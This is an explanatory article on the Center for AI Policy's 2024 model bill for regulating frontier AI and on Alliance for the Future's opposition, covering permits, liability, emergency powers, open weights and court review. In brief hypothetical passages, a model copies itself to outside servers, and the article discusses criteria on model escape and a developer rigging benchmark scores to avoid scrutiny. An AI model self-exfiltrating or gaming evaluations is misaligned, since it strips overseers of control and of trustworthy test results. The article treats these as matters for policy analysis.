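# Alliance for the Future's opposition to the Center for AI Policy's Responsible Advanced AI Act

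## The two groups and the bill

The Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 (RAAIA) is a model federal bill, a complete text that an outside group writes for legislators to adopt or borrow from. The Center for AI Policy (CAIP), a small advocacy group in Washington, wrote and promoted it in the spring of 2024. The bill never had legal force. If enacted, it would have created a federal agency for advanced AI, required developers to get permits for the most capable systems, and given the president emergency powers to stop AI work.

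Alliance for the Future (AFTF), another Washington nonprofit, opened in March 2024 to fight this kind of regulation. It opposes new AI agencies and licensing schemes, and the RAAIA contained both. Most of the disagreement concerns the bill's permits and emergency powers, but the underlying dispute is whether advanced AI is dangerous enough to need its own law.

### The Center for AI Policy

The Center for AI Policy (CAIP) began in June 2023 as four volunteers with no political experience, according to a May 2025 fundraising appeal by its executive director, Jason Green-Lowe. When it introduced itself in 2023, it listed Thomas Larsen as chief executive, Green-Lowe as legislative director and Jakub Kraus as chief operating officer. Its first money came from private donors and Lightspeed Grants, a grant program. Much of the volunteer team soon left. Green-Lowe took over as executive director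 and stayed responsible for writing and editing the model bill. The group had five or fewer full-time employees for most of its first year, but money was not the constraint at that point, as Green-Lowe recalled that several donors wrote six-figure checks in 2024 after a half-hour video call.

Green-Lowe is a Harvard-trained lawyer who previously worked as a product safety litigator, a compliance counselor for homeless shelters and a data scientist. He has written that litigation taught him how many loopholes there are between a law and its enforcement, that compliance work taught him how much harm red tape does, and that he drafted the bill with both lessons in mind. He also says he has been an effective altruist for 15 years. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to do the most good with the resources available, and part of it funds work on catastrophic risks from AI.

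CAIP wanted Congress to pass binding safety law for only the most advanced general-purpose systems. The chief dangers Green-Lowe named were bioweapons, an "intelligence explosion" in which AI rapidly improves itself, and a gradual loss of human control. CAIP's 2023 introduction went further than most Washington groups would. It said governments would probably have to prevent unsafe AI development for several years, which would require control of computing resources, an understanding of the risks and a readiness to shut projects down. CAIP meant its legislation to build that capacity. Much in the RAAIA that looks excessive for the AI of 2024 makes more sense as preparation for a later shutdown, although Green-Lowe has insisted that CAIP did not advocate a pause, only the government's ability to impose one.

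CAIP registered its first lobbyist in December 2023, and ProPublica's *Lobbying by Center for AI Policy, Inc* lists Kraus in that role. The group was a 501(c)(4), a nonprofit tax category that allows campaigning for particular laws and candidates.

### Alliance for the Future

Alliance for the Future (AFTF) took the same legal form. In its founding manifesto, published on the site From the New World, the group described itself as a coalition of entrepreneurs, technologists and policy experts who had "banded together to oppose the escalating panic around AI." It planned to tell lawmakers and the press about the benefits of the technology, and to speak for ordinary users, builders and founders. The group's founders blamed decades of economic and technological stagnation for the country's worst problems and saw AI as the way to end that stagnation. They described their opponents as well funded,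 but named no backers and asked readers for donations.

Brian Chau was the group's first executive director and its public voice. He had a background in pure mathematics, had worked as a machine learning engineer and wrote a newsletter on AI. Alliance for the Future's *About Us* now lists him as a former director and Perry Metzger, a computer scientist and entrepreneur, as chairman of the board. The other two board members are Jon Askonas, who teaches politics at the Catholic University of America and is a senior fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, and Guillaume Verdon, who runs the AI hardware startup Extropic. The staff list also includes Van Lindberg, an intellectual property attorney, and Neil Siefring, a former senior staffer in the House of Representatives.

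Verdon drew the most attention. Under the pseudonym "Based Beff Jezos" on X, he had helped found effective accelerationism, or e/acc. The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back* describes the movement's followers as wanting to press on into the unknown because people learn only by doing. Because Verdon sat on the board, some observers called AFTF the accelerationists' lobby. Chau declined the label in an interview shortly after the launch. He said that effective accelerationists hold positions on the meaning of life and the grand scale of humanity, whereas AFTF was a practical organization with a smaller scope.

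### March and April 2024

AFTF announced itself on X in March 2024, and its manifesto was circulating by the middle of the month. CAIP posted the RAAIA on its website on March 11. That first posting, the Center for AI Policy's *Responsible Advanced AI Act* (2024), presented the bill as matching the fourth of the "lines of effort" in the Action Plan of Gladstone AI, a firm that had written a 284-page report on AI risk for the US government. CAIP praised Gladstone's work, which drew on conversations with more than 45 government offices, nonprofits and AI labs, but did not endorse every suggestion in it.

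The Center for AI Policy publicly announced the model legislation four weeks later, on April 9. In its *Release* (2024), Green-Lowe called the legislation "a safety net for the digital age" and argued that private AI companies lack the right incentives to deal with the risk fully. This time CAIP supplied a one-page summary and a section-by-section explainer with the text. The draft had no congressional sponsors. Green-Lowe told Politico Pro the same day that CAIP had already held around 80 meetings on Capitol Hill about the draft and four briefings for congressional staff.

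AFTF's manifesto cannot be a reply to the April announcement because it came out weeks earlier. Its running text mentions neither CAIP nor the RAAIA. It opposes a class of activists and proposals that includes the bill.

The bill had no sponsor, as is common for model bills at first. In *Model Legislation* (2024), the page that accompanied the announcement, the Center for AI Policy invited congressional offices to use "part or all" of the draft and offered to help adapt portions of it. An office could, for example, take only the whistleblower section. Green-Lowe later described the bill as a proof of concept that gave policymakers something specific to argue over. He pointed out that Senators Hawley and Blumenthal had published a one-page framework in September 2023 but never turned it into a bill.

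Green-Lowe also wanted a finished text ready for the next time Congress was alarmed enough about AI to act, which might come only after a disaster. He believed that Congress had been that alarmed in the spring of 2023, but that the safety movement had no concrete policy to offer. AFTF's people later drafted legislation too. *Making SB 1047 Illegal* presents a draft federal bill that Chau wrote with Lindberg and the policy writer Dean Ball. The bill was meant to preempt state laws, or override them with federal law, and its main target was SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of large AI models.

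### What the bill would have done

The RAAIA centered on a new agency, the Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Administration ("frontier" is the field's term for the most capable systems of the day). The president would appoint its head, the Administrator, with Senate confirmation. After the bill was announced, Zvi Mowshowitz, a newsletter writer who favors regulation of frontier AI, reviewed it section by section in *RTFB* (thezvi, 2024). According to his review, senior officials could not own AI stocks, have worked at a frontier lab in the previous three years, or lobby for three years after leaving. To attract technical staff on those terms, the agency could hire faster than the government usually does and pay 150 percent of base salary in many posts.

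An acquaintance of his with experience in political work read the draft bill at his request. The acquaintance called it professional and "a very good v1," but thought it was a serious mistake to create a new agency when an existing one could take on the logistics and enforcement sooner.

What a developer owed the agency would depend on which of four tiers its system fell into.

| Tier | Systems covered | Main duty |
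|---|---|---|
| 1. Low concern | No capability likely to pose major security risks; at first, any system that used less than 10^24 FLOP in its final training run | None |
| 2. Medium concern | A small chance of acquiring such a capability; at first, any system at or above 10^24 FLOP that meets the test for no higher tier | Register the training plan in advance; test every month |
| 3. High concern | At least one capability that could pose major security risks, or capabilities at or very near the frontier | Obtain permits |
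| 4. Extremely high concern | Left open, with a definition due within 12 months of passage | Meet deployment rules, due within 30 months of passage |

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation by a computer, and the total used in training is a rough measure of a model's scale. The figure 10^24 is a million billion billion operations. It was only a starting point, since the drafters cared about what a system could do and used computing power as a stand-in until better tests existed. These capabilities included helping with bioweapons and cyberattacks, and acting as a fully autonomous AI agent.

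Under the bill, a company about to train a model slightly above the 10^24 line would first file a plan naming the people responsible, the maximum computing power, the system's purpose, where it would be trained and the final scores it was expected to reach on the agency's chosen benchmarks. The company would then test the model each month. If the model reached 80 percent on any of certain benchmarks listed in the bill, it would count as high-concern, and the company would have to stop training and report the result. In thezvi's view, the 10^24 line was too low, and it was odd to demand final scores for a model that did not yet exist.

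From the third tier upward, the developer would have needed four separate permits, covering the hardware, the training, the possession of the model's weights (the trained parameters that make it work) and the deployment. The fourth tier would probably have worked as a ban, though it was written as a stricter version of the third. The agency was to consider, among other things, whether a system's architecture was fundamentally safe, whether its makers had mathematical proof that it was robustly aligned (that it would reliably act as intended), and whether it was inherently unable to help with weapons of mass destruction or to copy itself without human help. For any system powerful enough to fall in that tier, thezvi answered no to all of these, with a reservation about future methods of proof. He did not object to the ban, but he complained that the drafters had left the tier's boundary blank,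 so nobody could tell how much the ban would cover.

The hardware provisions required the government to track high-performance AI chips. The draft left this term vague too, and thezvi asked which chips would count. The reason for tracking, Green-Lowe explained in 2025, was that the government had no list of the country's data centers and no quick way to find out who was building new ones. Officials would struggle to enforce an order to stop training if they did not know where it was happening.

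The bill would have imposed severe civil liability on AI developers. They would owe the public a duty of care, and both private parties and the government could sue them. Liability would be strict, with an exception for bona fide errors, so an injured person would not have to prove carelessness. It would also be joint and several, so if several firms shared the blame for a harm, the victim could collect the whole sum from any one of them. Developers could also face punitive damages. A developer could not defend itself by arguing that its model was open source or that nobody could have foreseen the model's misalignment. Green-Lowe argues for rules of this kind on the grounds that a company always knows things about its own system that a regulator does not, and that the prospect of paying for a catastrophe gives it a reason to act on them. He added that joint liability keeps a large developer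 from pushing the blame onto a partner with no money. thezvi accepted the principle but suspected that the draft went too far, and took this for an opening bid of the sort that model bills usually contain.

The bill backed its permits with criminal penalties. Training a model after the agency had refused a permit, knowingly breaking a permit's conditions, lying on an application and defying an emergency order would all be felonies, with prison terms ranging from 10 to 25 years. Using or improving a frontier model without a permit would be only a misdemeanor, with a sentence of six months to a year. As thezvi noticed, a developer who never applied would therefore face a far lighter sentence than one who applied, was refused and went ahead.

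The bill would also have protected whistleblowers who report concerns or violations, a provision thezvi approved in a single line, and required a yearly report to Congress. Its emergency section would have let the president suspend permits and halt frontier AI work for up to a year.

### AFTF's response on the record

No statement by AFTF or Chau about the RAAIA itself has turned up. One may exist, since the group launched on X and a post there in April 2024 could easily have left no trace elsewhere. Their available statements concern AI regulation in general or other bills. After the March manifesto, Chau wrote against California's AI bill for Reason, the libertarian magazine, as AFTF's executive director. AFTF's research page includes a policy brief on preemption and items on the governor's September 2024 veto of SB 1047.

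The recorded attacks on the RAAIA came from outside AFTF. The critics thezvi answered were Will Duffield of the Cato Institute, Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, Matt Mittelsteadt and Jeremiah Johnson, none of whom appears on AFTF's list of staff and scholars. The Center for AI Policy's *Letter to the Editor of Reason Magazine* defended the bill in reply to Chilson.

AFTF's opposition to the RAAIA is therefore inferred from its general position. The inference is close to certain for the agency and the permits, since the manifesto rejects "new agencies, organizations, and licensing schemes" that lock out competitors. It is weaker for the emergency powers, because the closest statement in the manifesto is a promise to resist laws that would give the executive branch powers of censorship.

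## The dispute over permits

AFTF opposes AI licensing of any kind, and permits were the RAAIA's main tool. Some of AFTF's objections closely match what the draft says, but others would apply to a much broader law than the one CAIP wrote.

### One developer's path through the bill

Suppose Ashdown, an invented company, plans to train a general-purpose language model with 5×10^24 FLOP, five times the threshold between the low and medium tiers. It registers its plan, starts training and runs the monthly tests. In the third month the model scores 80 percent on one of the listed benchmarks, so training stops and Ashdown needs the four permits for high-concern systems.

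Each permit had its own scope and its own list of things for the agency to weigh, as thezvi set out in his review.

| Permit | What it covers | When Ashdown must apply again | What the agency would weigh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | One particular collection of chips | It substantially changes or adds to the chips | Checks on customers, cybersecurity, protection against theft |
| Training | One particular system | It adds features missing from the original permit | Maximum intended capabilities and why they are safe, a theory predicting how capabilities will develop, a plan to halt if the theory fails, protection against the model's escape |
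| Weights | One set of weights | It wants to hold a different set | Knowledge of customers' identities, protection against theft, limits on access, how dangerous the weights are |
| Deployment | The final model, for a specific set of users | It substantially changes the model or the user base | Evidence of robust alignment, traceability, control over later modifications, ability to monitor and shut down, catastrophic risks |

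Few of these were fixed requirements. The draft let the agency write the scoring rules, set the passing mark and grade each application. Graders would also consider the applicant's insurance plans, its arrangements for reporting incidents, its demonstrated ability to forecast capabilities, and its "resources, abilities, reputation and willingness" to do what it promised. Ashdown would probably start badly on forecasting, because it had not planned for the test score that brought it into the permit system. The agency could also attach conditions, such as outside audits, caps on computing power or compulsory insurance.

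A panel of three, drawn at random, would decide each application with help from private technical evaluators. The draft called the human panelists "AI Judges." They would have 60 days to decide, though the draft allowed for the possibility that the agency would lack the capacity to meet that deadline. Ashdown could presumably seek the first three permits together. But the deployment permit covers a finished model, so the company would face at least two rounds of review, and its training run would be on hold during the first.

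After a refusal, Ashdown could go to a standing appeals board, which could consider the case from scratch, and then to the courts. thezvi thought this was backwards, because criminal courts give defendants repeated chances on the grounds that convicting the innocent is the worse mistake, while he thought the worse mistake here was approving a dangerous model. Jules Robins, who read the bill at his request, thought the structure already leaned toward refusal and approved of that. Robins pointed to a second official at the agency, who would have legal standing to challenge an Administrator for not being cautious enough.

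If Ashdown resumed training after a refusal, the people responsible would face the bill's felony penalties, but deliberately lowering the model's benchmark score to escape scrutiny would be only a misdemeanor. thezvi wanted to make that a felony too, because he saw no difference between rigging a test and lying on a form. Ashdown would be most tempted to rig the test, since a score of 79 percent would have let it keep training.

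### AFTF's case against licensing

AFTF is not known to have commented on these permits, but it makes a general case against licensing in the manifesto and in a short policy paper, *AI as a Statistical Process*.

Alliance for the Future (AFTF) argued that licensing AI would be like licensing statistics. It described AI as a family of statistical methods for turning data into predictions, ranging from programs that one engineer could write in a night to billion-dollar models. Forecasters have long used simpler related methods to predict elections, inflation, share prices and the spread of viruses. Those older models can also go wrong and do damage, and some need enormous computers. AFTF cited the US government's global weather model, which had a half-billion-dollar upgrade in 2020. AFTF expected nearly every company to use AI within decades, and argued that licensing would therefore put officials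 inside all of them, deciding what software they could download and what formulas they could write down.

AFTF wants the law to act where harm occurs. A firm that trades shares by algorithm is already responsible for its algorithm's legal compliance and for the losses it causes, whatever technique it uses. When someone writes a C++ program to defraud people, courts punish the fraudster and leave other C++ programmers alone. AFTF considers this approach fairer and more practical than licensing, which burdens everyone who uses a method because a few would abuse it. Chau told Politico in March 2024 that it was not worth harming the vast majority of innocent users to go after bad actors. He would, however, support, or at least not oppose, a new law that went after bad actors and did negligible harm to the average user.

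The same technique poses different dangers in medicine, robotics and finance, and Alliance for the Future also expects the regulators of those fields to judge these dangers better than a general AI agency could. It would assess any proposal by whether the proposal addresses a specific, empirically measurable problem, draws on existing expertise in the field, and fits existing rules. The RAAIA would have difficulty meeting the first criterion, since the catastrophes it was meant to prevent have not happened, and the second, since it would set up a new agency.

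AFTF also sees licensing as a way for established companies to regulate newer rivals out of existence, and the draft supports this objection better than any of its others. A panel that scores resources and reputation will tend to prefer a famous laboratory to Ashdown. The bill had a grandfather clause for existing systems, which favored companies already in the market. It also required a new application for each substantial change, which is routine for a company with a large legal department but a serious burden for a startup. The draft promised support for small businesses and waived the application fee for some applicants, but neither measure changed the scoring. thezvi, who shares CAIP's aims, read the reputation clause as a sign that following the rules would not entitle anyone to a permit. He warned that it could shut out newcomers or companies that had annoyed the government.

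AFTF's comparison with statistics is a good argument against licensing AI in general, but it is much less persuasive against the RAAIA, which did not do that. CAIP used a threshold so that ordinary statistics would fall outside the law. An election forecast never comes near 10^24 operations. Even the government's weather computers, at the 24 quadrillion calculations per second that AFTF cites, would have to run nonstop for about 16 months to reach that number, and a physics simulation has no training run to count.

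### CAIP's case for permits

Punishing harmful acts after the event works if a court can still remedy the harm and the guilty party can pay. The Center for AI Policy was concerned with "risks that could kill millions of people or cause civilization to collapse," where neither would be true. It also wanted liability, but as a complement to permits.

CAIP did not expect companies to take enough care on their own. Green-Lowe wrote in 2025 that companies are under heavy pressure to release new products quickly, and that a company that slows down alone will be left behind. He argued that voluntary standards do not fix this because a single holdout can release a dangerous system and because companies break their promises. As an example, he said OpenAI had abandoned, at no financial cost, its pledge to devote 20 percent of its computing power to safety research. Outside evaluators also have little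 leverage, because a developer that hires them by choice can give them an early version of the model and very little time. A developer has a reason to give them proper access if it needs the government's approval to deploy.

He also responded to the claim in AFTF's manifesto that restricting "dual-use" models, which have both civilian and military uses, would lead to American deaths. Much of China's progress, he argued, comes from following and reverse-engineering American work. Stricter security at American data centers would slow that transfer and, he thought, more than make up for the time American companies lost to safety checks. He gave no figures for either effect.

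The dispute over permits stems from a disagreement about how likely a catastrophe is. In a research note, Alliance for the Future (AFTF) rejected the idea that AI could improve itself almost without limit in a matter of weeks, arguing that research progress is continuous and slowly diminishing. It also set out to answer people who think even a 0.01 percent chance is enough to worry about. If AFTF is right about the risk, the permits would bring burdens and almost no benefit, but if CAIP is right, a rule that waits for a measurable problem may come too late. thezvi agreed that this was the main disagreement, and said that anyone who sees little catastrophic risk in future systems should oppose every version of the bill.

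### Were weather models covered?

The two sides also disagreed about what the draft contained. Chilson wrote in *The Authoritarian Side of Effective Altruism Comes for AI*, his Reason article attacking the bill, that the new agency would govern systems "from weather forecasting to weapons." Green-Lowe replied that this was deeply misleading and that the bill explicitly exempted weather models.

Neither description is accurate. The permit section provided a "fast-track" form of less than two pages, with no application fee. The uses that should qualify included weather forecasting, self-driving cars, fraud detection, search engines and image generators. Developers of weather models in the high-concern tier would still have had to apply, but developers of models trained with less than 10^24 FLOP would at first have had no obligations to the agency. Chilson was right that the agency's authority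 could extend to weather models, but he left out how few requirements their developers would have faced.

Critics who worry about AI risk objected to the fast track for the opposite reason. The fast track sorted systems by their purpose, but thezvi thought their underlying capability mattered instead. He doubted that image generators belonged on the list. Robins feared that a powerful model built for a narrow task might pick up broad abilities, for instance if the best way to predict supply and demand was to forecast the whole Earth system.

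### Could an open-weight model get a permit?

AFTF had the most at stake over open source. In its manifesto, the group argued that published models save others the cost of training their own, let talented engineers without money or an institution take part, and expose security flaws to public scrutiny. Chau told Politico that he would strongly oppose anything that prevented the publication of open-weight models, even if courts ruled that the Constitution did not protect the weights.

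Chilson said the bill would have made open-source projects verify and track all their users and ensure that each had a "legitimate, pro-social interest." Green-Lowe called the tracking claim false. Open-source developers would pay no application fee, he wrote, and regulators would have to apply the safety rules fairly so they would not disadvantage open approaches.

Most open models of the time would have needed no permit. The largest version of Meta's Llama 2, AFTF's example, has 70 billion parameters and was trained on about 2 trillion tokens, or fragments of text. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, its training took roughly 8×10^23 FLOP, just inside the low tier. Llama 3, which Meta released nine days after CAIP announced the bill, was trained on about 15 trillion tokens. By the same estimate, its 70-billion-parameter version took about 6×10^24 FLOP, which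 is medium-tier and close to Ashdown's figure. Meta would have had to register such a model and test it monthly, but could then have published it as long as it stayed below the high-concern line.

Open models above that line had poor prospects of getting a permit. The draft required the agency to consider both the risks and the benefits of open systems and ruled out automatic decisions. A panel therefore could not refuse an application merely because the weights would be public, but it still had to apply the deployment criteria. A developer that has published its weights cannot trace who uses them, keep them out of particular countries, control later modifications or shut the model down. It also cannot promise that the model will stay aligned, because anyone can retrain it. An open model would fail outright on five of eight considerations by thezvi's count, and he could not see how one could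 pass.

The weights permit posed a further difficulty, regardless of scoring. Possessing a high-concern model's weights required a permit, and the agency would grade a developer on how well it kept the weights from people without one. Publishing the weights would make them available to everyone, including those people. Green-Lowe's points about fees and fairness are correct but do not address this problem. Chilson overstated the reach of the tracking rules by leaving out the tiers, but he was largely right about the most capable systems. The bill allowed open weights for these systems in principle but would almost certainly have kept them off the market.

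### Prior restraint

In a statement that thezvi quoted, Will Duffield of the Cato Institute called the bill an "abjectly unconstitutional system of prior restraint," meaning a government ban on speech before publication. Duffield gave no reasoning there, and thezvi mainly responded by complaining that people at Cato say this about every bill.

Alliance for the Future (AFTF) had supplied some of the reasoning, arguing that models are software and that the First Amendment protects the distribution of software. Its footnote points to the case of Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician who wanted to publish encryption code in the 1990s, when federal export rules required a license for it. In 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that his source code was expression and that the licensing scheme was an unlawful prior restraint. The precedent is weaker than it sounds, because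 the court withdrew that opinion when it agreed to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing. The panel also relied on the fact that programmers read source code to exchange ideas, and nobody reads billions of model weights that way. Chau acknowledged to Politico that there was more dispute about weights than about code and data, which the experts he had consulted were confident were protected. He thought courts would probably protect weights as well.

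A May 2025 ruling is less favorable to AFTF's side. In a wrongful-death suit against the chatbot company Character.AI, Judge Anne Conway, a federal trial judge in Florida, declined at that early stage to hold that a chatbot's output is speech. The decision binds no other court and concerns output, not weights, but it suggests that judges will not simply assume that everything involved in a language model is expression.

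The objection is stronger against some of the four permits than others. Buying or running chips is hard to describe as speech, but a permit to publish weights is much closer to a license to publish. In *Freedman v. Maryland*, a 1965 case about film censorship, the Supreme Court held that a censor must decide promptly, go to court itself and carry the burden of proof. Under the RAAIA, the developer would have carried the burden of proof and would have had to go to court after a refusal. If judges came to treat weights as speech, they would probably strike down the permit to publish them, and the wide discretion to judge an applicant's reputation would make that permit even harder to defend. With "abjectly," Duffield claims more certainty than the law yet supports, and his objection is weak against the hardware permit in particular.

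### The threshold and the 2025 redraft

CAIP maintained that the RAAIA would burden only the most advanced systems. That was a fair description of the permits but a doubtful one of the registration duty, which began at 10^24 FLOP. *Tracking Large-Scale AI Models*, a survey by the research group Epoch AI, counted 81 models above 10^23 FLOP in 2024. Only some of those would have reached the bill's threshold, which is ten times higher. No current count of models above 10^24 was found, but the number must have grown since then, because developers keep adding more. The European Union set its threshold for general-purpose models with "systemic risk" at 10^25, and Ashdown's model would fall below it. The RAAIA required a yearly review of the high-concern thresholds, but thezvi noted that the review covered only whether they were adequate and should also have covered whether they were still necessary.

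The Center for AI Policy (2025) changed its approach in the Responsible AI Act, a new draft released that April, which exempted any developer that spent less than $1 billion on training. Ashdown's run would cost roughly $7 million to $10 million, assuming Nvidia H100 chips that do 4×10^14 useful operations a second and rent for $2 to $3 an hour. The company could spend nearly a hundred times as much and still be exempt. The redraft also exempted narrow AI with limited applications, so Green-Lowe's 2024 claim about weather models was now broadly true.

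Private auditors would take over most of the work that the 2024 draft had given to the panels. A developer above the threshold would hire independent auditors to confirm that its safeguards were adequate, and a new federal office would review the audit before issuing a deployment permit. Green-Lowe called the scheme "more Republican-friendly" and less reliant on bureaucracy and administrative law. The new bill also narrowed the hardware rules. Chilson had complained that the first bill would make it a crime to buy or give away a single covered chip without the right form. The new one would require reports only from wholesalers that sold at least 100 specialized chips in a quarter.

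These changes resolve much of AFTF's complaint about incumbents, because a company that spends $1 billion on training is unlikely to be a startup. They do not resolve its objection to licensing, because the government could still block a release if it found the audit unsatisfactory. The Center for AI Policy considered even this version roughly the minimum needed to protect humanity. A 2026 federal draft also dropped the veto and relied entirely on private audits after training, according to *A View from DC*, a column from the privacy association IAPP. Even without a permit system, the Trump administration used export controls in June 2026 to force Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models out of public access, according to the Center for American Progress.

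## The dispute over emergency powers and checks on the agency

The permit system depended on developers applying and on panels spotting a danger in advance. The RAAIA would also have let the government stop work already under way. When the Center for AI Policy released the bill, Green-Lowe said the government had to be prepared "to intervene rapidly in an AI-related emergency." The emergency powers drew some of the harshest criticism of the draft, as did several clauses that limited what Congress and the courts could do about the agency's rules.

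### What the government could do

The president could declare an emergency over an AI-related risk to national security. According to thezvi, the government could then suspend permits, stop activity related to frontier AI, require safety precautions, seize model weights, limit access to hardware and impose a general moratorium. It could also take "any other actions consistent with this statutory scheme" that the Administrator deemed necessary against an imminent major security risk.

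According to Chilson, after a presidential declaration the Administrator could seize and destroy hardware and software, have guards remove people from a facility, and take full control of the site. The FBI and federal marshals would have to help. He also listed powers to subpoena witnesses, compel testimony and conduct raids, even for "proactive" investigations.

### How long an emergency could last

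Accounts of the bill give three different time limits for its emergency powers. Chilson wrote that the Administrator could shut down the whole frontier AI industry for six months on his own authority. Green-Lowe replied that this was inflated, and that the powers would lapse after two months without the president's approval. thezvi wrote that an emergency declared by the president could last up to a year, and that anything longer would require Congress.

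These figures are easier to reconcile as stages of one emergency. Suppose the RAAIA is in force and, on March 1, 2027, a model belonging to Ashdown, the invented developer from the permit example, copies itself to servers outside the company.

| Date | What happens | Whose figure |
|---|---|---|
| March 1, 2027 | The Administrator halts frontier AI work without waiting for the president | None needed |
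| May 1, 2027 | The halt lapses unless the president has approved it | Green-Lowe, two months |
| September 1, 2027 | A halt with the president's approval may reach its limit | Chilson, six months |
| May 1, 2028 | If the president declared an emergency on May 1, 2027, it ends unless Congress extends it | thezvi, one year |

The September date is the least certain. Six months may be the longest that an Administrator's order could run with the president's approval, in which case Chilson had the right number but left out the condition. This is a guess, since neither he nor Green-Lowe explained it that way. It is also unclear from the accounts whether the president's year would include time already spent under the Administrator's order. If it did not, Ashdown could be shut down for 14 months without a vote in Congress.

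Green-Lowe's correction is important, but it does not fully answer the objection, because two months is a long time for one appointed official to be able to stop an industry. The one-year limit, however, was stricter than ordinary emergency law. Under the National Emergencies Act of 1976, a president can renew a declared emergency every year without Congress's approval, and presidents have kept one concerning Iran in effect since 1979.

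### The charge of authoritarianism

Chilson called the emergency powers "dictatorial" and the bill as a whole "shocking in its authoritarianism." He also objected to the agency's everyday independence. It would be funded by the fines and fees it imposed, which would give it a reason to impose more and would weaken Congress's control over its budget. Agency employees could be prosecuted for "willfully and intentionally" refusing to perform their duties under the act, so a later administration that wanted to leave the law unenforced would be asking its staff to risk criminal charges.

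He also objected that the Administrator could easily tighten the rules but would have difficulty loosening them, which he called a one-way ratchet. A commenter on a copy of thezvi's review made the same point, writing that the agency had almost unlimited authority to make permits harder to get but had to make findings before making them easier to get. The commenter also called the shortened notice period for new rules "really wild," counted at least 50 measures with no precedent in federal law, and thought that enacting so many at once would almost certainly do more harm than good.

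In his letter, Green-Lowe defended the emergency powers as a reasonable precaution but disputed only the criticism of their duration. He did not address the seizures, the agency's funding or the ratchet. Chilson's description of the powers as "unchecked" was still too strong, since the president had to approve a long halt and Congress had to approve a very long one, but Green-Lowe did not answer Chilson's account of how much the government could do before those approvals were required.

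### Limits on Congress and the courts

thezvi skipped the rulemaking sections on his first reading because he took them for boilerplate, and relied on a summary by Google's Gemini chatbot. He went back to them after Chilson posted an excerpt from Section 6 on X, arguing that its six paragraphs tried to get around any check from Congress or the courts.

The first of these paragraphs concerned the Congressional Review Act, a 1996 law that gives Congress a quick way to overturn an agency's rules. Major rules normally take effect only after 60 days, so that Congress has time to review them. The RAAIA would have let the Administrator skip this delay by notifying Congress that waiting would interfere with containing a major security risk. Existing law already allows this in emergencies, but the president has to make the decision. Congress could still have overturned the rule afterward, so Chilson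 was wrong to say that the bill tried to exempt the Administrator from the act.

The bill's next paragraph is much harder to defend. Under current law, when Congress overturns a rule, the agency may not issue another that is substantially the same. The RAAIA would treat a rule as different if it changed at least one material threshold or consequence by 20 percent. Suppose the agency set a fine of $1 million for failing to register a training run, and Congress overturned the rule. The agency could reissue it with a fine of $800,000. It could also waive the waiting period, so the new rule would apply at once. Congress would have to pass another resolution to overturn it, which the president who had appointed the Administrator could veto.

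thezvi, who defended most of the bill, conceded this point to Chilson. He called the device "clearly shenanigans," especially in combination with the waiver, and said the drafters should remove it outright. He proposed that an agency should instead have to flag any new rule that might resemble a rejected one. Congress could then send it back, or accept it if a small change or an election had altered its view.

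The bill was also carelessly drafted in places. The 20 percent clause cites the wrong section of the Congressional Review Act, and a later clause preserves the emergency powers "granted by Section 11," although Section 11 covers permit appeals and the emergency powers are in Section 16.

Another paragraph was meant to protect the agency from the major questions doctrine, under which the Supreme Court requires clear authorization from Congress before an agency can make decisions of great economic or political importance. The RAAIA stated that Congress intended to delegate this authority, by "any and all of the methods described in this Act," and that courts should interpret the act broadly. thezvi disliked the language but doubted that Congress could keep up with the technical decisions itself. This is the least troubling of the clauses because it provides the explicit statement that the Court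 has asked Congress for. It would still have left Congress with little say over how the agency used its authority.

The standard for court review was more unusual. Courts ordinarily set aside an agency rule if it is arbitrary or poorly reasoned. Under the RAAIA, a court could not weaken or set aside a rule that made a frontier AI definition or scoring criterion stricter unless there was clear and convincing evidence that doing so would pose no major security risks or that the Administrator had exceeded his authority. Rules that loosened a requirement had no such protection. A developer would struggle to prove the absence of major security risks, and the bill delegated so much authority that it would be difficult to show the Administrator had exceeded it. An arbitrary rule could therefore survive because nobody could prove that removing it was safe. thezvi was "not loving it" but thought the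 two exceptions were reasonable, and assumed that courts would strike down anything that went too far.

The bill's severability clause, which governs what happens if a court finds part of the law unconstitutional, caused a separate argument. It told courts to keep the rest of the act in force unless doing so would be counterproductive for reducing major security risks, and to amend an unconstitutional part so that it reduced those risks "to the maximum extent permitted by the Constitution." Matt Mittelsteadt misread the clause when he said that it almost literally declared AI "too scary to follow the constitution." thezvi was alarmed at first but came to think it was good law, since it let courts carry out what Congress had intended, though he acknowledged that the American system does not permit this by default. Federal courts generally refuse to rewrite statutes, which they regard as Congress's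 job, so the instruction to amend would probably have had little effect.

### AFTF's general objection

The Alliance for the Future (AFTF) is not known to have commented on these clauses, but its general position clearly conflicts with a moratorium. AFTF wants the law to punish only the people who do harm, whereas a general moratorium would stop every frontier developer because of a danger that might come from one. AFTF's *Response to a NSF/OSTP Request for Information* (2025), submitted to the Trump administration, argued that "permissionless" AI development is key to the country's economy and security.

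In its manifesto, AFTF warned that a crackdown becomes much harder to undo once it has begun, and gave nuclear energy as its example. This fits the ratchet well, but AFTF's stated reason for opposing new agencies is that they lock out competitors. It did not argue in the manifesto that they escape control by Congress or the courts. Chilson made that argument, and AFTF likely agreed with it, but there is no record of AFTF saying so.

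### When there is no time to pass a law

The main defense of the emergency powers is that a dangerous AI system might cause harm before Congress could act. thezvi asked what opponents would want a president to do about an AI system that posed an imminent threat to human survival, and whether the answer was to ask Congress for a law. He disliked states of emergency and accepted that a government allowed to break the law in an emergency will create emergencies in order to break the law. But he expected a president to act anyway, and thought acting under some other name would be worse. He saw elections as the democratic check. One reader of his review wondered whether the government would simply fire missiles at Google's data centers and argue about the legality afterward.

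He also believed that the president already had this power in practice, but the law is less certain. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills to keep them running during the Korean War, because Congress had not authorized it. A president who shut down an AI laboratory without a statute might also lose in court, or might have to rely on a law written for another purpose. This strengthens the case for writing an emergency power into law in advance, while Congress can still set its limits.

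However, urgency does not justify everything in the draft. It is a much better argument for a quick order against a particular system than for a year-long halt to the whole industry. It is an even weaker defense of the 20 percent clause and the standard for court review, which applied to ordinary rules as well as urgent ones. The drafters answered in the severability clause that even a short interruption in enforcement could allow catastrophic harm. If that is true, almost any check on the agency is dangerous, but readers who doubt it will find the draft's approach alarming.

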